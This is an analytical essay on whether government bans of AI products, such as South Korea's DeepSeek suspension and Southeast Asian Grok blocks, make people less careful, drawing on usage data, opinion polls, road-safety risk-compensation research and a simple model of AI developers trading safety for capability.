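Most government restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025, like Australia's, covered only official devices. South Korea also restricted consumers, though lightly. DeepSeek's apps disappeared from the Korean app stores on 15 February while the company worked with the privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) notes that the website also stayed open. Nam Seok, the regulator's head of investigations, advised users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information until DeepSeek had fixed the problems. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

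South Korea has daily usage counts from the tracking service Mobile Index, though the local press read too much into them. Korea Economic Daily's *"Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* reported that DeepSeek had 191,556 users on 28 January, 96,751 two days later and 74,688 on 4 February. New installations fell from 171,257 to 20,452 over the same week. The newspaper attributed the fall to security concerns, particularly a government warning.

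The dates do not fit that explanation well. About four fifths of the fall in users had happened by 30 January, and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety did not send its warning to ministries and regional governments until 4 February. Use peaked during the Lunar New Year holiday, when curious people had time to try a famous new app, and many of them would have dropped it anyway. Earlier news about privacy may have put some people off, but the user counts don't show how many left for that reason and how many lost interest.

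ChatGPT's daily users rose from 605,574 to 739,957 in the same week. After the download ban, Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* reported a further jump, from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th and 855,979 on the 18th, and credited the ban. That comparison is weak too, because the 16th was a Sunday and a product that people use for work would be expected to gain users on Monday. DeepSeek's apps had also left the stores on Saturday evening, so the Sunday figure is not a pre-ban baseline. ChatGPT's weekly total had been climbing since January.

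Some Koreans probably did switch from DeepSeek to ChatGPT. Those who left because DeepSeek's servers are in China, and then typed the same things into ChatGPT, may simply have removed one risk. It would be risk compensation if they typed more because ChatGPT now seemed the safe choice. (Warning labels raise a similar concern, that people may trust unlabelled items more.) The ministry's letter of 4 February asked officials to be careful with generative AI in general and named ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek, but nobody has shown whether ChatGPT's new users had heard that the warning included it.

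Nam's advice could have provided a direct test, since deleting an app and withholding personal information are both precautions, but nobody has reported how many people followed it. One analysis estimated that about 1.2 million Koreans were using DeepSeek on their phones in late January. The regulator told Associated Press that it had no user estimate of its own.

### Grok and the "nudification" ban

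Indonesia's block on Grok in January 2026 was the first direct action any state took against the platform, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. Malaysia and the Philippines followed, and both had restored access by 26 January, ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported. Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks. An official announced on 1 February that access would return "conditionally", after X, the social network that hosts Grok, committed in writing to comply with the law, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

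There are no published usage counts for these three countries like the ones from Korea, and no survey of whether people changed what they posted or believed. The official statements were not especially reassuring. The same Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, said the ministry would keep checking X's measures and "will not hesitate to take corrective action", including another ban, Marketing-Interactive reported.

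Lifting a ban may reassure people more than imposing one. A ban warns the public that something is wrong with a product. When the product returns, people may conclude that officials have examined it and are satisfied, even if officials have only a written promise. The blocks in Italy, South Korea and Southeast Asia were all lifted, the longest after about ten weeks. South Korea's regulator did give the public a reason to stay wary. Four days before DeepSeek's app returned, the regulator announced that the company had transferred users' data and prompts without permission at launch, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

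The EU's ban on nudification has no planned end and covers much more than a block on one product would. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban applies to systems that companies sell for this purpose and to general systems that they sell without reasonable safety measures. The text that Jarovsky reproduces also prohibits using such systems, and covers realistic video and audio as well as still images. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured a response.

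Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, announced that the Parliament had "secured an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. People who already have an open-weight image model on their own computers can still run it, and the authorities will struggle to catch someone who makes a picture at home. Someone who hears only about the ban might wrongly think the images will stop. If a school dropped its lesson on fake nudes because the apps are now illegal, that would be a clear case of risk compensation, but nobody has reported such a case so far.

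### Do people trust AI more when it is regulated?

Many policymakers assume that the right rules will make people trust AI. *Regulating for trust* identifies 16 factors that affect trust in automated systems and examines how far regulation can influence each. This provides a framework for assessing the assumption, but surveys provide little evidence about it.

People who have never heard of a rule can't feel safer because of it. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey of 1,001 Germans by the polling firm Forsa for the TÜV Association, which represents technical inspection bodies. It found that 72 percent had never heard of the AI Act and 68 percent had little or no confidence in official efforts to control the risks of AI. More people would know about a block like Italy's, because the sudden loss of a popular chatbot is much easier to notice than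 a regulation, but many of them would still doubt that the government had dealt with the problem.

Who imposes a ban may also matter. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center poll in 25 countries, which found that people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI. More of them trusted the EU than the United States or China. If the same is true of bans, a domestic ban would reassure people more than a foreign one, but the poll did not test this.

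*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced forms of it. The results may help explain why people want bans, but they can't show whether a ban changes how much people trust AI, because that would require surveying people before and after one.

Even if a survey found that trust had risen, that would not show that people had become less careful. ChatGPT came back to Italy with an age check and more rights for users, so an Italian who trusted it slightly more in May than in March may have been right to. People can also trust a chatbot more and use it more often while checking its answers as carefully as before. The extra use may expose them to more risk, and it can count as risk compensation if they use the chatbot more because they feel protected,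 even though they have not dropped a precaution. A survey question about trust can't show which of these things has happened.

People's stated views of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University reported in a poll headline that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. If people keep using AI even as they come to dislike it, there is little reason to assume they would stop checking its answers as they came to trust it.

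### American opinion before and after June 2026

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the only one of these events with good opinion polls from both before and after it, and they do not show that the public became calmer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent expected more good. In September the figures were 53 and 34 percent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls "little changed". A two-point difference in such polls could easily be chance.

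Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys. Pew happened to run its survey on 22–28 June, while Fable 5 was offline. It found 52 percent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent more excited than concerned, while 37 percent chose the middle answer. Pew has no matching figure from the weeks before, so the result doesn't show whether the withdrawal changed anyone's views. The ratio of concerned to excited people has also risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now, and a week's change would be hard to see within a shift of that size.

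The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey might provide a better test, because the center questioned 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July and Fable 5 came back in the middle of that period. Nobody has reported comparing the answers from before and after 1 July, though it would take little work. One limitation is that people who reply late to a survey may differ from those who reply early.

By September, Americans had heard a lot of other news about AI, including warnings about AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the September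 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. If the public had thought in June that the government had solved the problem, people probably would not have answered this way three months later.

The polls differ on the trend. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry in the same month that Quinnipiac found little change. Both could be right, because thinking that AI poses serious risks is different from expecting it to harm one's own daily life. Sampling may also matter, since YouGov uses an opt-in panel and Roser left out such polls because they can be badly biased. Neither result suggests that the public was reassured. But if the withdrawal did calm people for a few weeks, the September news could have erased the effect before anyone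 measured it.

### Reassurance or warning?

The existing data can rule out only extreme versions of risk compensation and of the warning effect.

ChatGPT use grew in South Korea, whereas a strong general alarm about chatbots would have reduced it. The fall in DeepSeek's users is consistent with a warning effect limited to that product, although fading novelty may explain most of it. In Italy, searches for VPNs are evidence against a strong warning effect only among people who missed ChatGPT enough to look for a way back to it. The search data don't cover people who stayed away because they took the regulator's concerns seriously, since they would not have needed a VPN.

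The American polls make a large and lasting fall in worry unlikely. They can't show whether smaller reactions in opposite directions cancelled out.

The usage data reveal little about whether people felt safer with the products that were left, which is the most important question. ChatGPT's growth in South Korea would look the same whether its new users thought it was safe or merely wanted a working chatbot. The same person might also delete DeepSeek because of the warnings and then paste a medical report into ChatGPT because nobody has banned it. App trackers would show that DeepSeek lost a user and ChatGPT gained one. To find out whether people had become less careful, researchers would have to ask them what they typed into ChatGPT before and after the ban.

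## When would a ban be expected to make people less careful?

Theories of risk compensation come mostly from research on driving, and they disagree about how much of an added protection people offset by taking more risks. Sam Peltzman's economic theory leaves the amount open. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist, thought that people eventually offset all of it. Klebelsberg, who also studied drivers, thought the result depended on whether people feel safer than they are. None of them wrote about software bans, so the predictions here are inferred from their theories. Most people would probably change their behavior little. A ban is most likely to backfire when it removes a small part of the danger and people think it has removed a large part.

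### Peltzman: safety makes risk cheaper

Peltzman treated risky behaviour as something people buy. A driver who goes faster gets home sooner, or has more fun, in exchange for a higher chance of dying on the way. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes how a safety device changes that exchange. With a seat belt on, each extra bit of speed adds less to the chance of death. People usually buy more of something when they have to give up less for it, so drivers speed up.

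Suppose a company installs security fixes ten days after they come out, and each day of delay adds 0.2 percentage points to its chance of a serious breach this year, for a total of 2 points. If a ban then stops a fifth of the attacks, each day adds only 0.16 points, and the same ten-day delay adds 1.6. But waiting also benefits the company, because it saves overtime and lets other firms discover which fixes are faulty. Since each day of delay now adds less risk, Peltzman would expect the company to wait longer. At eleven days the added risk is 1.76 points, and the company has lost 40 percent of the reduction from the ban. At twelve and a half days the added risk is back to 2 points, and at fifteen it is 2.4, higher than before the ban. The theory doesn't predict which of these delays the company will choose.

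Vrolix also describes a later version, by Dulisse, in which a partial offset is the most likely result. It treats a safety measure like a pay rise. People give up some of the added safety for other things they want and keep the rest, so they usually end up safer than they were, but less safe than the engineers promised. They may also take the extra risk in unexpected ways. Another economist, Orr, extended Peltzman's idea beyond speed to choices such as letting teenagers drive or setting out when tired. After a ban, a security team might likewise keep patching on schedule but be more relaxed about which suppliers can log in to its network, so patching records alone might not show the response.

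In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman suggested that drivers became less careful because the rules had reduced the harm from an accident by more than the market would have done. A ban is similar in that companies did not choose it as part of their own security plans. Any safety it brings is therefore more than they had planned for, and they can respond by taking less care.

Peltzman has since called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but says that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response (*Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). Evans (1991), however, objects to the theory itself in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. He points out that people leaving work will wait for a slow lift and stroll to their cars, and finds it implausible that the same people, once driving, weigh a few seconds saved against a slightly higher chance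 of death. He does allow that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can put a price on time. Hospitals and banks likewise know what overtime and downtime cost, so Peltzman's account may fit a security department better than it fits a motorist.

### Wilde: a fixed target for risk

In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour until the risk they feel matches the risk they are willing to accept, called their target. The resulting accidents affect how much risk they feel, after a lag. The company in the example would have a target of 2 points, so it would gradually move to a delay of twelve and a half days and stay there. The ban would help only while the company was still adjusting.

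A safety measure therefore has a lasting effect only if it changes the target. Wilde proposed changing it by rewarding people for behaving safely and avoiding crashes, and punishing them for the opposite. A ban doesn't reward or punish people in this way, but it could still lower the target by convincing them that they had been accepting too much risk, which is how the warning effect would look in Wilde's terms. A company whose target fell from 2 points to 1.5 would patch faster after the ban than before it, and would keep doing so.

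The main objection is that nobody can measure the target. Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher cited by Vrolix, complains that Wilde doesn't explain how people set their targets or how anyone could observe them. Without a measurement, the theory is compatible with any result. A defender can say that the target held if breaches return to their old level after a ban, and that it moved if they stay lower. Evans, who compared the theory's defenders to people who think the earth is flat, adds that researchers who estimate felt risk from crash rates can only show that crash rates are related to crash rates.

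Wilde's thermostat model would also work badly for computer security. Drivers get constant feedback from bends, brakes and near misses, but a hospital may go ten years between serious breaches, and it often can't tell whether a quiet month was due to good defences, a ban or luck. Even if its managers had a target level of risk, they would have trouble keeping to it. Despite these problems with the model, Vrolix finds broad agreement that road users do adapt to some measures. The dispute is over Wilde's claim that they adapt completely.

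### Klebelsberg: feeling safe and being safe

Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety, which is how safe a situation is, from subjective safety, which is how safe it feels. By his account, a measure helps when it raises objective safety more than subjective safety, and increases harm when it raises subjective safety more. For example, if a council cuts back the trees at a road junction, drivers can see further, which makes the junction safer, but they also feel safer and may approach it faster. If they overestimate how much the clearer view helps, accidents may increase. Klebelsberg preferred to call this "safety compensation" because people are responding to a feeling of safety (*Is risk compensation a personality trait, an attitude or a behaviour?*).

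People can misjudge how safe they are more easily after a ban than after a change to a car. A driver with new brakes learns within a day roughly how well they work. Nobody can see the attacks a ban prevented, so people have to judge its effect from headlines, official statements and their own guesses.

According to *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010), the economist Kip Viscusi, who studied product safety rules, thought a more-than-complete offset was hard to produce in a model like Peltzman's unless people misjudge the chance of an accident. If a ban stops a fifth of attacks, a company that knows this would normally keep some of the benefit, but one that thinks the ban stopped half may relax its precautions so much that it ends up less safe than before.

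Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz build a model in which people judge very low and very high risks fairly well but badly underestimate moderate ones. In some circumstances, these people are better off in a less safe environment because it leads them to choose a level of risk that they judge more accurately. By the same reasoning, banning a notoriously dangerous AI model could backfire if its users move to one with a moderate risk that they underestimate. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz's result proves only that such cases can exist, and nobody has shown that people misjudge the risks of AI products in this way.

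### Who would react to a ban?

Hedlund's four conditions (visibility, effect, motivation and control) help identify who is likely to relax. According to the rules of thumb that Vrolix reports, people compensate only if every condition is met. They won't compensate for a measure they don't notice, for example, however much they would like to relax. Adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake, because one very low score should be enough to prevent compensation. "Effect" includes changes to the task itself as well as to how dangerous it seems.

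The table applies the conditions to three groups after a ban on somebody else's model. The scores are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Condition | Security team | Rival developer | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | High: the ban is in the news | High: a competitor has lost a product | High for users of the model, lower for others |
| Effect | Low: the same alerts and the same queue of fixes | High: new customers, and a new reason to fear the government | Low to medium: another chatbot does much the same job |
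| Motivation | High: patching means overtime and downtime | High: faster releases bring in money | Medium: checking answers is tedious |
| Freedom to relax | Medium: insurers, auditors and regulators set some schedules | Medium to high: depends on the rules for new models | High: nobody is checking |

A ban doesn't change the list of flaws that a security team has to fix. Evans knew of no measurable response to a safety change that road users couldn't see. He expected strong responses to changes that drivers can feel, such as better brakes or tyres, and thought that reading about a safety improvement had a minuscule influence. A ban is hard to place under this rule because everyone notices it, but most people only by reading about it. If security staff behave like Evans's drivers, they will carry on as before. But a head of security who does respond to a headline can change the patching schedule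 for thousands of computers in a single meeting, whereas a driver controls only one car.

The rival developer best meets Hedlund's conditions for responding to a ban, but it could become either less careful or more careful. It gains customers and may feel less pressure to prove that its own model is safe while attention is on the banned one. It has also just seen a government take a competitor's product off the market, which is a good reason to test more carefully. Hedlund's conditions don't distinguish between risk compensation and this warning effect.

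Private users are the most free to become less careful after a ban, but they may have the fewest precautions to drop, since someone who never checked a chatbot's answers can't check them any less. The more likely change is that a careful user trusts the replacement a little more because it is still legal.

Elvik thought that the general theories were too vague to test and proposed six more specific factors, which he adapted from work by Bjørnskau and Amundsen. As Vrolix lists them, people are more likely to adapt to a measure when:

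- they notice it easily;
- they had already changed their behaviour because of the hazard;
- it makes a large physical difference to the road or vehicle;
- it makes accidents less likely, as opposed to less severe;
- an accident would cause little material damage;
- they can gain something by changing what they do.

For bans, the most useful factor is whether people had already changed their behaviour in response to the hazard. Drivers slow down for a bend, and Elvik (2022), in *Which is the more important for road safety*, estimates that this removes about 70 percent of the danger the bend would otherwise add. If engineers straighten the road, drivers speed up again, which is reasonable because they had slowed down only for the bend. Similarly, an office that had blocked a particular chatbot's website can stop maintaining the block once the chatbot is gone. The mistake is to drop a general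 precaution because one hazard has gone. For example, a hospital that began patching its software quickly in the month a new model came out might slow down once that model is withdrawn, even though quick patching also protects against other threats.

Security teams should compensate for a ban less than Elvik's distinction between likelihood and severity suggests. On that distinction, people compensate more for measures that make accidents less likely than for measures that limit the damage. A ban belongs to the first group because it makes attacks less likely but doesn't limit the damage from one, as a good backup would. However, the usual explanation for the pattern is that drivers get immediate feedback from measures such as better brakes, but none from an airbag until they crash. A ban gives a security team no feedback either, so in that respect it is more like an airbag, and the compensation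 should be weaker.

The material damage an organization could suffer also matters. A small shop that could restore its website in an afternoon may be more inclined to relax after a ban than a hospital that could lose its patient records.

### How much relaxing is too much?

A formula shows when relaxed defences would outweigh the benefit of a ban. In this formula, harm is the threat (the number of attacks) multiplied by vulnerability (the average damage per attack, given the defences). A ban actually cuts the threat by a share s, leaving 1 − s of it, while people believe it cut the threat by a share b.

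Suppose first that people give back all the safety they think they have gained. If they believe the threat has halved, they let their vulnerability double. In general they multiply it by 1/(1 − b). If they give back only a share c of the believed cut, they multiply it by 1/(1 − cb). Harm after the ban, as a multiple of harm before it, is therefore:

(1 − s) / (1 − cb)

The ban backfires when this is greater than 1, which happens when cb is greater than s.

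Suppose people think a ban has halved the threat (b = 0.5) and give back 30 percent of that (c = 0.3). Then cb is 0.15, and vulnerability rises by about 18 percent. If the ban actually removed 10 percent of the threat (s = 0.1), the multiple is 0.9/0.85, and harm rises by about 6 percent. If it removed 20 percent, the multiple is 0.8/0.85, and harm falls by about 6 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured b or c for an AI ban, and the limited evidence on s comes from comparisons between the withdrawn models and their rivals.

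In the second case the ban still helps, but by 6 percent instead of the 20 percent people might have expected, so the offset is about 70 percent. In the first case it is about 160 percent. Evans wrote the same idea as an equation, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the expected change. His f is the negative of the offset. It is zero when nobody reacts, −1 when the reaction cancels the whole gain, and below −1 when the measure does harm. A positive f means that people became more careful. He called it "human behavior feedback" because he thought that using terms such as "risk compensation" meant assuming an explanation that nobody had established.

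In the formula, Peltzman's theory leaves c open, while Wilde's thermostat sets it at 1. If c is 1 and people judge the ban correctly, so that b equals s, harm returns exactly to its old level. Klebelsberg's rule that harm rises when felt safety grows more than real safety also needs c to be 1. If c is 0.3, harm would still fall slightly even if people believed a ban was three times as effective as it was. So false reassurance makes a ban backfire only if people act on enough of it.

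The value of s is easy to get wrong because it has to be a share of everything the relaxed defence protects against, which for patching means all attackers who exploit software flaws. If a banned model was used in 40 percent of AI-assisted attacks, these made up a quarter of all attacks, and half of the model's users switched to something else, the ban removed 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5 percent, of the threat. A manager who remembers only the 40 percent and gives back 30 percent of it will end up with about 8 percent more harm than before the ban.

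Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that "child proof" caps had caused this kind of spillover, making parents less careful with medicines in general, including those without the new caps. The caps gave those other medicines no protection (s was zero), so any loss of care could only do harm. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* names misperception and spillover as separate reasons why a safety rule's benefits may disappear, and both could apply to a ban on a single AI model.

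Organisations may react differently. If only a fifth relaxed as in the example, and the ban removed 10 percent of the threat, total harm across equally exposed organisations would still fall by about 7 percent, though those that relaxed would be worse off. Around 63 percent would have to relax before the ban increased total harm. This is one reason a ban could harm particular hospitals or companies without increasing total harm across the country.

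The warning effect is a negative b in the formula. If people take the ban to mean that the threat is 20 percent larger than they had thought, and make up 30 percent of the difference with better defences, then a ban that removes 10 percent of the threat lowers harm by about 15 percent. This is more than the ban's supporters promised, because the ban also frightened people into protecting themselves better.

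The formula omits the possibility that attackers will seek out organisations that have relaxed, which would raise the threat again. It also omits any defensive tools that went offline with the model. And c probably differs between a precaution that requires weekend overtime and one that runs automatically.

Researchers can estimate the missing quantities. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) had 200 people try cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The participants thought the new lighters were safer, and there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. Viscusi and Cavallo then used the relationship between perceived risk and precautions to estimate how much care people would give up. In the formula's terms, they compared b with s and then estimated the effect of c.

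### When a developer spends its safety on capability

Under the formula, people who relax too much are making a mistake. But *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a developer that understands the risk perfectly and still becomes more dangerous after a safety improvement.

The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The AI either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is 1 − C/S, so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. Survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI. The developer wants to make its expected value as large as possible:

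(1 − C/S)(C + k)

Increasing C by a small amount changes this at the rate 1 − 2C/S − k/S. The developer should keep going until that rate reaches zero, which happens at C = (S − k)/2. Putting this back into 1 − C/S gives the chance of survival that the developer chooses:

1/2 + k/(2S)

This holds when S is greater than k. If S is smaller, even the first step in capability is not worth taking, so the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. Above k, every increase in safety work lowers the chance of survival, towards one half.

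The table shows this for k = 10, in arbitrary units. The last two columns also assume that capability beyond 15 brings the developer no further benefit.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 15 | Survival, limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 5 | 75% | 5 | 75% |
| 40 | 15 | 62.5% | 15 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 45 | 55% | 15 | 85% |
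| 200 | 95 | 52.5% | 15 | 92.5% |

The reason is close to Peltzman's. Each unit of capability lowers the chance of survival by 1/S, so doubling the safety work halves that loss. When S goes from 20 to 40, the developer triples C from 5 to 15, although only doubling it would have kept the risk where it was. At a capability of 5, the developer is cautious because most of what it stands to lose is the 10 units of ordinary life (k). As the AI grows more valuable, those 10 units become a smaller part of the total, and the developer has less reason to be cautious. If k were zero, survival would be 50 percent however much safety work anyone did. If k were negative, meaning that the developer thought life without AI worse than extinction, more safety work would raise the chance of survival.

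The developer's expected value rises from about 11 when S is 20 to about 30 when S is 100. The developer knowingly accepts the extra danger, which everyone else also bears without having chosen to.

The result no longer holds if there is a limit on useful capability. With the limit at 15, the developer stops expanding capability once S reaches 40, and all further safety work increases the chance of survival. Trammell compares this to aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Safety improvements at first led more people to fly and then, once there was little to gain from flying recklessly, made each flight much less dangerous.

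The model's pessimistic prediction applies only to a developer that is holding back because of the danger. In 2024, Trammell thought that safety worries were barely restraining AI companies, but expected that to change as systems became more powerful. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that these worries now restrain at least one company some of the time. If a safety improvement persuaded a company to release a model it had held back, that would be the response Trammell describes.

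Unlike safety work, a ban restricts C and leaves S unchanged. Suppose the law capped the capability of the developer in the table at 5 when S is 40. Survival would rise from 62.5 to 87.5 percent, and the developer could not offset the gain by raising capability. Trammell recommends looking for measures of this kind where safety work would prompt too much compensation. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a ban to make the banned developer more dangerous, provided that the developer obeys it and doesn't shift its effort to another risky system.

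The model is less useful for everyone else. It has only one developer, so it doesn't cover what happens when one company's product disappears and another's becomes more valuable. It has no hospitals or users who could relax their defences. It also leaves out crowding out, because the developer does no safety work of its own that it could cut. The formula for survival was also chosen for convenience, although Trammell shows that the same results follow from any formula in which more safety work lets the developer increase capability proportionally without changing the risk.

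In the model, false reassurance could greatly reduce a rival's chance of survival. If S is 20, but the rival takes a ban on someone else's model as proof that the government will catch dangerous systems in time, it may behave as if S were 40. It would then choose a capability of 15 instead of 5, and the true chance of survival would fall from 75 percent to 25 percent. For this to happen, the rival would have to believe that the government was protecting it from its own mistakes. A company that expected to be banned next would have a reason to choose a lower capability.

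## What has road safety research found?

Drivers sometimes take more risks when they feel better protected, but most road safety measures researchers have studied still save lives overall. Estimates of how much of the benefit is cancelled by riskier driving range from none to all of it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they compared it with.

### Peltzman's forecast

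Peltzman's 1975 study used American data from 1947 to 1972. From the mid-1960s, federal rules required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. As Vrolix explains, Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how road deaths depended on alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. He then projected the death rate forward and compared it with the actual rate. The rules seemed to have made no difference to total deaths. Deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and there were more accidents that damaged only property, as one would expect if better-protected drivers were driving more aggressively.

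This result depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the old trend pointed to 50,000 deaths a year, but growth in lorry traffic would have pushed deaths to 55,000 without the rules. If 50,000 people died, the rules saved 5,000 lives, but a comparison with the old trend would suggest they had no effect.

Crandall and Graham redid the analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and several factors that Peltzman had left out: how much driving took place on rural roads and on motorways, lorries' share of the traffic, and the average weight of cars. The extra nine years also gave safer cars more time to replace old ones. Crandall and Graham found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was much too small to offset the lives saved inside cars. Their results partly supported Peltzman's finding about pedestrians but contradicted his finding of no net benefit.

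### Seat belt laws

Vrolix cites estimates that a seat belt cuts a driver's or front passenger's chance of dying in a crash by 40 to 50 percent. Laws requiring people to wear belts have mostly reduced deaths by less than that figure might suggest, and many researchers have blamed risk compensation. Vrolix sets out to summarise the belt studies that support this explanation, so readers can infer little about the balance of evidence from how many the review includes.

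Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for traffic, petrol prices and the seasons. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, but deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists, whom the law did not protect. Harvey and Durbin accepted that something other than the law might have been responsible.

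To test for risk compensation, the geographer John Adams used British data to compare vehicles that the law covered with vehicles that it didn't. He found that pedestrians and cyclists fared worse with the covered vehicles. Shannon and Szatmari then adjusted for how far each kind of vehicle travelled, and part of the difference disappeared. Dulisse reviewed both analyses, argued that they included irrelevant data, and estimated from the same records that the law had raised injuries to pedestrians and cyclists by 7 to 13 percent.

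American states passed their belt laws at different times, which makes it easier to separate a law's effect from a national trend. William Evans (not the Evans who criticised Wilde's theory) and John Graham compared all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. The laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. In states where the police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, deaths rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. Evans and Graham regarded the evidence of harm to other road users as weak, and the offset as small compared with the lives saved. They also warned that drivers might need several more years to finish adjusting.

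Cohen and Einav re-examined the question in 2003 using data on how many people in each state wore seat belts. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belt wearers drove more carelessly. A law can therefore fall short of official predictions for reasons other than risk compensation.

Other researchers recorded driving in Newfoundland before and after its seat belt law, and in neighbouring Nova Scotia for comparison. Newfoundland's drivers did not go faster, follow more closely, turn through smaller gaps or react differently to yellow lights. A longer study in England found that drivers took sharp bends more slowly eight or nine months after the seat belt law there than a year earlier. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads, but men didn't, and speeds on four-lane roads and following distances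 didn't change. With that many measurements, one or two would probably change by chance.

Experiments in which the same person drives with and without a seat belt have given more support to the theory of risk compensation. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts round a track, and those who drove first without a belt sped up when they put one on. Janssen tested drivers on a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands. Drivers who normally went without a belt drove faster when they had to wear one, and in a follow-up, new wearers were still driving faster and tended to follow other cars more closely. These experiments study people whose protection has just changed, who are a minority of the drivers seen in roadside observation.

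### Why death counts and observed driving disagree

A seat belt law can save fewer lives than engineers expect even if nobody drives differently. In a group of 100 drivers, for example, 40 might already wear belts, 40 might start because of the law and 20 might refuse. Belts halve the chance of dying in a crash. If all 100 are equally likely to crash, the law should cut deaths by 25 percent. But people who ignore a belt law may ignore other rules too. If the 20 refusers are three times as likely to crash as everyone else, deaths fall by only 17 percent. An analyst who expected 25 percent might conclude that riskier driving had cancelled a third of the benefit, when in fact the people most likely to die still weren't wearing belts.

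Roadside observers can make the opposite mistake. They measure average behaviour at a few places, but deaths are rare and depend heavily on a few people who are drunk, tired or showing off late at night. If one driver in twenty became much more reckless after a law, the number of deaths might rise even though average daytime speed on a main road would hardly change.

Israeli police records suggest that reactions to safety systems can be concentrated among drivers who are prone to violations. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched every speeding ticket from 2018 with the country's register of 2.6 million private cars. They studied three systems, which warn drivers when they drift out of a lane, get too close to the car in front, or are near a pedestrian. They estimated that car models with these systems had roughly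 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets. When they adjusted for parking tickets, as a sign of general rule-breaking, the difference remained only among models whose drivers were prone to violations.

The comparison is between car models, though, rather than the same drivers before and after they got a warning system. People who buy well-equipped cars may already have been faster drivers. The pattern is still a good reason not to rely on averages, because a small group that reacts strongly could matter more than a large group that doesn't react.

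Death counts and observation also cover different kinds of behaviour. Speed cameras would not record the wider choices that Orr described, such as letting a teenager drive. Death counts would include the effects of those choices, but mixed with the effects of fuel prices, road building and better hospitals.

### Brakes that drivers feel and airbags that they don't

Some of the best evidence for risk compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. In a trial that Vrolix describes, a Munich taxi company fitted them to some of its otherwise identical cars. Over several years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the rest, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and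 caused more near misses. When the researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, analysed a further year of accidents, they again found no overall benefit, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads.

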